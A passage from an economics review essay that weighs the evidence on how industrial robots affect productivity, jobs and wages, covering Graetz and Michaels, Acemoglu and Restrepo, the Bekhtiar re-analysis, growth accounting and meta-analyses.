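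The national figures rely on the assumptions that a robot does the work of three people and saves 30% of the cost. About 18% of workers produce tradable goods, so one robot per thousand workers nationally means 5.6 per thousand in that sector. Those robots replace about 17 workers per thousand, or 1.7%. That kind of work makes up two thirds of production costs, so saving 30% on 1.7% of it raises the sector's productivity by about 0.33% in the model.

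That is a small gain to set against the displaced workers. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, robots can raise employment if they save enough money, because cheaper production increases demand for the tasks people still do. Graetz and Michaels' estimates imply much larger gains from the same American robots, around 3% in the robot-using industries even on the cautious calculation from raw robot density. So the two studies differ on productivity at least as much as on jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that reasonable changes to their assumptions made little difference to the national losses, but those changes were much smaller than a tenfold increase in the productivity gain.

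### Industries against places

Part of the difference comes from what each study compares. When a car plant lays people off, nearby shops and builders lose customers. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's direct regressions, which skip the instrument's second stage, a zone loses 0.45 points of employment per unit of exposure. Manufacturing accounts for only 0.16 of those points, and most of the rest is in local services and construction. Graetz and Michaels left shops and most other services out of their sample, and their country fixed effects remove any change that all of a country's industries share.

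This can also explain why wages move in opposite directions. Workers who keep their jobs in a robot-using industry may earn more, while those who lose them compete for other work and push down pay across the area. Acemoglu and Restrepo also compared wages within groups of the same age, sex, education and race, so the departure of low-paid workers distorts their figures less.

But even comparisons between industries show job losses in the United States. Across 19 American industries, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers was associated with about 0.75% lower employment between 1993 and 2007 (standard error 0.35). Value added rose in the same industries, so they were producing more with fewer people. The employment estimate is sensitive to the controls, and the loss grows to 1.97% without those for Chinese imports and broad industry groups.

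Graetz and Michaels could easily have missed a loss at the American rate of 0.75% for each added robot per thousand workers. Their top quarter of cells added an average of 3.5 robots per million hours, or about 6.4 per thousand full-time workers. At the American rate, that would cut hours by about 5%. They estimate that hours in the top quarter rose by 0.045 log points relative to the bottom quarter, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.21. A 5% loss is well within that interval, so the two studies may not disagree at the level of industries.

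Comparisons between firms can make robots look much better for employment. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found that French manufacturers that adopted robots expanded their employment while their competitors shrank. Looking only at the adopters would suggest that robots create jobs. National industry totals include the losses of domestic rivals, but not those of foreign ones. If German carmakers automate and take business from Spanish carmakers, Graetz and Michaels' comparison across countries would show robots raising employment in the German industry, even if the two countries together have fewer jobs in carmaking.

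### Is the United States different?

In their 2018 article, Graetz and Michaels gave two possible reasons why Acemoglu and Restrepo's results differed from theirs. The IFR has no data on robots below the national level, and technology may affect workers differently in the United States.

Acemoglu and Restrepo predict each zone's exposure from its industry mix rather than counting its robots. They found more robot integrators, the companies that install and program robots, in zones with higher exposure. This suggests that the robots went roughly where predicted, though it cannot show how many each zone received.

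An American exception would also barely show in Graetz and Michaels' averages, where the United States is one of 17 equally weighted countries. The best evidence for such an exception comes from Germany. Using methods similar to Acemoglu and Restrepo's, Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and colleagues (2021) found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* that robots also reduced manufacturing employment in German local labour markets, but new jobs in services offset the losses. The choice of method therefore cannot explain why total employment fell in the United States and held up in Germany. The main difference is in services, which lost jobs in the exposed American zones and gained them in the German ones.

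In contrast to the German pattern, the European Union as a whole also saw large local job losses, according to work by Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler that Kapetaniou and Pissarides cite in *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment*.

Kapetaniou and Pissarides try to explain why countries differ. In their model, robots easily replace assembly workers, but managers, researchers and sales staff work with what the automated part of the firm produces, so more output from the robots creates more work for them. Total hours can rise even if demand is not very responsive to price, as long as the price elasticity of demand exceeds the elasticity of substitution between the automated output and the staff who work with it. Countries with better research institutions and more engineers get more out of each robot, so they create more of this complementary work and win more export orders.

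To test this, Kapetaniou and Pissarides used yearly data on ten industries in 13 countries from 2006 to 2016. They measured each country's capacity for innovation by averaging six scores from the World Economic Forum's surveys of senior executives, on topics such as company research spending and the supply of scientists. In electronics, robots sharply reduced hours worked in countries with low scores, such as Italy and Spain, but increased them in countries with high scores, such as Germany and the United States. In transport equipment, the effect in high-scoring countries was close to zero or slightly positive. In agriculture, mining and utilities, robots replaced labour regardless of a country's score.

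These results could help explain why Graetz and Michaels found so little effect on total hours, since gains in some countries may have cancelled losses in others. But they don't explain the American losses, because the United States scores well on innovation, and on this theory its industries should have fared about as well as Germany's. The theory also concerns hours within robot-using industries, whereas most of the jobs lost in exposed American zones were outside manufacturing. A better explanation would have to show why laid-off factory workers, and the shops and builders that depended on them, recovered less well in Michigan than in Germany.

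## Do the results survive re-analysis and newer data?

The link between robots and productivity survives re-analysis at roughly half to two thirds of its original size, but most of the results for workers do not. The main challenge comes from three economists in Vienna, Karim Bekhtiar, Benjamin Bittschi and Richard Sellner, who reran Graetz and Michaels' own code on a narrower set of industries. They circulated a first version in February 2021 and a heavily revised one that December, and Bekhtiar and colleagues published the final article in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2024. The coefficients below come from the December 2021 version. The published article keeps its main conclusions on productivity and prices, according to Schneider (2024), in *Do robots boost productivity?*

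### Industries without robots

Four of the 14 industries (agriculture, construction, utilities, and education with research) hardly used robots. In 2007, each had fewer than 0.1 robots per million hours worked. Bekhtiar and colleagues calculated that these industries added an average of 0.032 robots per million hours between 1993 and 2007, or about one robot for every 17,000 full-time workers. Manufacturing and mining added 1.8 per million hours.

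This gap mostly disappears in percentile ranks. Education had an average rank of 44 and textiles 46, although textiles added five times as many robots per hour worked as education did.

Another problem with the 2SLS estimates is that they cannot include industry fixed effects. On a plot of robot adoption against replaceable hours, the four industries form one cluster and most of manufacturing forms another, so the slope depends heavily on the gap between the clusters. Other differences between the clusters, such as those between factories and schools, can therefore look like effects of robots.

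Manufacturing and mining differ from the other four industries in many other ways. Manufacturers and mines compete on price worldwide, while governments regulate utilities and subsidise farming, and schools mainly serve their own country. Hours worked fell by about 16% in manufacturing and mining over the period but rose by about 2% in the other four industries. Graetz and Michaels' own 2SLS estimate had already dropped sharply when they left out three of these industries.

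### Factories and mines only

Bekhtiar and colleagues re-estimated the effects without the four industries and added controls for imports from China and Eastern Europe and for the age of the workforce. Age matters because robots mostly replace middle-aged workers, so firms have more reason to automate where such workers are scarce. An ageing workforce may also affect productivity directly. Four countries lack age data, which leaves 12.

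These are their 2SLS estimates with all the controls, using replaceable hours as the instrument (standard errors in brackets). The skill rows are in percentage points and the others in log points.

| Outcome | All 14 industries | Manufacturing and mining |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.207 (0.312) | 0.614 (0.294) |
| TFP | 0.905 (0.217) | 0.716 (0.230) |
| Output prices | −0.879 (0.289) | −0.496 (0.298) |
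| Hours worked | −0.682 (0.317) | 0.617 (0.356) |
| Average wage | 0.049 (0.037) | −0.054 (0.011) |
| High-skilled share of hours | 4.3 (2.1) | 0.9 (0.3) |
| Low-skilled share of hours | −13.7 (4.9) | −0.5 (0.6) |

The productivity effect falls by half and the TFP effect by about a fifth. The price effect is no longer statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that prices did not fall, because the estimate is still more than half its earlier size and its confidence interval runs from about −1.08 to 0.09.

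The estimate for hours changes from negative to positive. Since hours were falling in most factories, this means that they fell more slowly in industries with more robots. When Bekhtiar and colleagues controlled for changes in output and prices, the coefficient dropped from 0.617 to 0.055, so the industries that adopted robots seem to have kept more of their workers by selling more. They may have taken some of those sales from rivals abroad, so the result does not show that robots preserved jobs overall.

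The estimated effect on wages depends on both the sample and the controls. With controls close to the original ones, the 2SLS estimate is 0.084 in all 14 industries and an insignificant −0.021 in manufacturing and mining. Bekhtiar and colleagues found a significant loss only after they added the workforce controls. That loss was 0.054, or about 5% over 14 years in the cells with the most robot adoption relative to those with the least. OLS gives −0.016 and industry fixed effects give −0.020, neither of them significant. So the original wage gain looks doubtful, but the evidence for a loss is also fairly weak. The negative sign at least agrees with the wage losses that Acemoglu and Restrepo found in American commuting zones.

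In the restricted sample, the fall in the low-skilled share almost disappears. This was the only result on skills that Graetz and Michaels kept in the 2018 version. OLS and fixed effects instead show the middle-skilled share shrinking, by 1.6 and 2.6 percentage points, which would match the usual finding for computers. But the 2SLS estimate is only −0.4 and not significant, and Bekhtiar and colleagues called the evidence inconclusive.

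Bekhtiar and colleagues were much harsher in their first version, writing that the original effects "collapse" when one looks only at manufacturing, where the plain OLS estimate for productivity was 0.024. Even in that version, the productivity effect reappeared once they controlled for the age of the workforce. By December they described it as half as large rather than absent.

### An instrument that changes direction

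The second instrument, reaching and handling, has a more basic problem with monotonicity, the condition that an instrument must move robot adoption in the same direction everywhere. Suppose a higher score raises adoption by 10 percentile points in heavy industry but lowers it by 5 in light industry, and the two sectors are equally large. Suppose also that 10 points of adoption raise productivity by 1% in heavy industry and 3% in light industry.

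A higher score then raises productivity by 1% in heavy industry and lowers it by 1.5% in light industry. On average, productivity falls by 0.25% and adoption rises by 2.5 points. 2SLS divides the first average by the second, so the estimate would be a 1% fall in productivity for every 10 points of adoption, even though robots raise productivity in both industries.

Across all 14 industries, those with more reaching and handling in 1980 adopted more robots. Within manufacturing, Bekhtiar and colleagues found the opposite, with a first-stage coefficient of about −4.5 compared with 2.1 in the full sample. The 2SLS estimate for productivity also changes sign, from 1.02 to −0.99. Manufacturing industries with more reaching and handling had faster productivity growth but adopted fewer robots, and 2SLS divides the first relationship by the second, so the estimated effect is negative.

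This reversal doesn't prove that reaching and handling discouraged any factory from buying robots, because the first stage compares different industries, and those with a lot of this work may have had other reasons to adopt fewer robots. Either way, the instrument can't be used within manufacturing. In the full sample, the two instruments gave almost identical estimates for productivity (1.02 and 1.03), probably because both separate factories from schools and building sites, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seemed.

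The replaceable hours instrument holds up better. A higher share of replaceable hours predicts more robot adoption in both samples, and the first-stage F statistic in manufacturing and mining is about 22 even with every control included.

### What happens to the 0.36 points

The critique weakens Graetz and Michaels' estimate of 0.36 points a year much less, because their regression includes industry fixed effects, which already remove any constant difference between factories and schools. The original estimate was based on a coefficient of 0.352, and the same regression on only manufacturing and mining gives 0.374.

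Yet when Bekhtiar and colleagues repeated the calculation for the whole economy, the estimated loss in productivity without robots fell from 5.1% to 3.5% (about 0.25 points a year). They did not explain why the total fell while the coefficient rose, but the likely reason is that the gain now applies to a smaller part of the economy.

Graetz and Michaels applied an average loss of 15.8% to about a third of the economy, which gives 5.1%. If the average cell in the restricted sample is also 49 percentile points above the rank at which robot density did not change, a coefficient of 0.374 means a loss of 16.7%. An economy-wide loss of 3.5% would then require manufacturing and mining to make up about 21% of the economy, a reasonable share for rich countries in this period. On this reading, nearly a third of the original gain came from farms, building sites, power stations and schools that had almost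 no robots.

Bekhtiar and colleagues preferred their 2SLS coefficient of 0.614, which implies a loss of 4.4%, or about 0.31 percentage points a year. The corresponding coefficient for all 14 industries is 1.207, which implies a loss of 13.5%. They considered that loss unreasonably high and took it as another reason to leave out the industries without robots.

The critique also has weaknesses. The restricted sample with full controls has only 120 cells, from 12 countries and ten industries. The 95% confidence interval for productivity runs from 0.04 to 1.19 and overlaps widely with the interval for all 14 industries (0.60 to 1.82), so we can't be sure that the effect halves. The estimate of 0.614 is also only marginally significant. It is 2.1 times its standard error, but a cautious test would require about 2.3 because there are only ten industries.

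Percentile ranks alone do not explain the halving, because the 2SLS estimates also fell when Bekhtiar and colleagues used the raw change in robot density or its logarithm and dropped the four industries. With full controls, the estimate fell from 0.151 to 0.085 for the raw change and from 0.99 to 0.68 for the logarithm. But replacing percentile ranks with either measure makes the replaceable hours instrument weak in the restricted sample (F statistics of 2.1 and 4.0).

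The OLS results in the restricted sample are more informative about how returns change as robots accumulate. Raw density has almost no relationship with productivity (0.007, standard error 0.007), but log density has a significant positive one (0.239, standard error 0.096). The logarithm gives the first few robots more weight than later ones, so this pattern fits the diminishing returns that Graetz and Michaels suspected.

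### After 2007

Factories worldwide had 5 million robots in use in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China, which is missing from the 1993–2007 sample, installed 354,000 that year, about three times as many as the United States, South Korea, Germany, Italy, France and Spain combined.

Research on productivity has not kept up with this growth. Bekhtiar and colleagues extended their analysis to 2010–2015, and their 2SLS estimate for manufacturing and mining was 0.749 after rescaling to 14 years. That is slightly larger than the 0.614 for 1993–2007, but the standard error is 0.562, so the effect could be zero or twice as large. The newer EU KLEMS release gives workforce age only for manufacturing as a whole, so the controls that had made the earlier estimate more precise were much less useful.

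In *Robots at work: recent evidence with new data*, Almeida and Sequeira (2022) applied Graetz and Michaels' method to 14 countries and 13 industries. They found that the productivity effect fell from 3.4–6.4 percentage points in 1997–2007 to 1.2–2.3 in 2008–2017, depending on the regression. These appear to be yearly gaps between the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked cells, since Graetz and Michaels' own estimates come to 4.1 points a year with OLS and 6.2 with 2SLS.

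Most of the decline came from a smaller effect on output. In the 2SLS regressions with country fixed effects, the effect of robots on value added fell by as much as 78%. Almeida and Sequeira concluded that robots were still saving labour but adding much less to production.

The financial crisis is a serious problem for this comparison. The later period starts in 2008, just before output collapsed in many countries' factories, where the robots were. When Bekhtiar and colleagues included 2008 and 2009 in their analysis, their productivity estimates were also much lower, which is why they started in 2010. Almeida and Sequeira also kept agriculture, construction, utilities and education in their sample, so the objection about industries without robots applies to both periods. Returns to robots may well have fallen after 2007, but the recession could explain a good part of the measured drop.

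### Adding up what robots cost

Growth accounting, the method behind the figures for steam and computers, avoids regressions on robot adoption altogether. It relies on robots' share of national income, which depends on what it costs to use a robot for a year. Cette, Spiezia and Nobile, in *The contribution of robots to productivity and GDP growth in advanced economies*, calculated the yearly cost as

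$$C = P\,(i + \delta - \pi)$$

where P is the price of a robot, i the interest rate, δ the depreciation rate and π the yearly change in robot prices. Take a robot that costs $50,000, with interest at 3%, depreciation at 10% and prices falling by 8% a year. Its owner gives up 21% of its value, or $10,500, each year.

For 29 countries between 1960 and 2022, this method gives tiny contributions. Cette and colleagues then tried a second method, in which they inferred the value of robots from Graetz and Michaels' 2SLS coefficient on raw density (0.144 per robot). They attributed 24% of the effect to the additional capital and 76% to TFP. The results for 1995–2005, in percentage points of growth a year, are very different:

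| | From robot prices, capital only | From the 2SLS coefficient, capital only | From the 2SLS coefficient, with TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.009 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Euro area | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| France | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| United States | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The euro area figure of 0.32 was calculated with Graetz and Michaels' coefficient, so it cannot confirm it. The same applies to an earlier paper by Cette, Devillard and Spiezia, *The contribution of robots to productivity growth in 30 OECD countries* (2021), which also relied on their estimates. If Bekhtiar and colleagues' figure of 0.085 for manufacturing and mining is more accurate than 0.144, these contributions would shrink by about 40%.

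The calculation from robot prices is independent, but it counts only the robot itself and includes no gain in TFP. Software and installation can triple the cost, though even tripling the euro area figure gives less than 0.02 points a year. Cette and colleagues suggested that the IFR undervalues robots, that the price index misses improvements in quality, or that Graetz and Michaels overestimated the effect.

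A regression limited to manufacturing gives a figure between these extremes. Andre Jungmittag and Annarosa Pesole studied nine manufacturing industries in 12 European countries for the European Commission. According to the ITIF (2019), an American technology think tank, they found that doubling the number of robots relative to other non-computer capital raised labour productivity by 6.9%.

Robot density in Graetz and Michaels' sample rose about two and a half times, so a similar rise in robots relative to capital would have made manufacturing around 9% more productive. If manufacturing is a fifth of the economy, that would add a little over 0.1 percentage points a year to overall productivity growth. This rough conversion probably overstates the effect, because other capital per hour was also growing.

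### Pooling the studies

By the end of 2024, Schneider had collected more than 1,800 estimates from 81 studies and found strong signs of publication bias. Small studies produce noisy estimates, and if researchers and journals prefer positive, significant results, the low estimates tend to stay unpublished and the published average is too high. After correcting for this, Schneider concluded that robots had given productivity "at best a marginal boost". In a June 2025 revision covering 85 studies, he changed this to a small boost. Schneider works for VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, so he has no obvious motive to play robots down.

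To combine such varied studies, Schneider converted their results into partial correlations, which measure how closely robots and productivity move together when other factors are held constant. They do not translate into percentage points of growth, so his conclusion does not directly contradict a figure like 0.25, though it makes the higher estimates harder to believe. His results also suggest that firms face adjustment costs when they have few robots and diminishing returns when they have many.

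Productivity gains in factories can also be offset elsewhere in the economy. Among the studies that Schneider reviewed, Capello and colleagues found no effect of robots on labour productivity across 260 European regions between 2013 and 2017. They attributed this mainly to workers moving from manufacturing into less productive sectors. A comparison between manufacturing industries would miss the effect of that move.

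Meta-analyses put the average effects of robots on workers close to zero. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025), in *Robots vs. Workers*, combined 644 estimates for employment and 195 for wages and found minimal effects overall, but losses in some settings, such as the United States and manufacturing. *Robots and wages* (2025), a larger meta-analysis with 2,468 estimates, also puts the average wage effect near zero. It includes evidence that researchers studying the United States have tended to select negative results, so the published American wage losses may be somewhat exaggerated on average.
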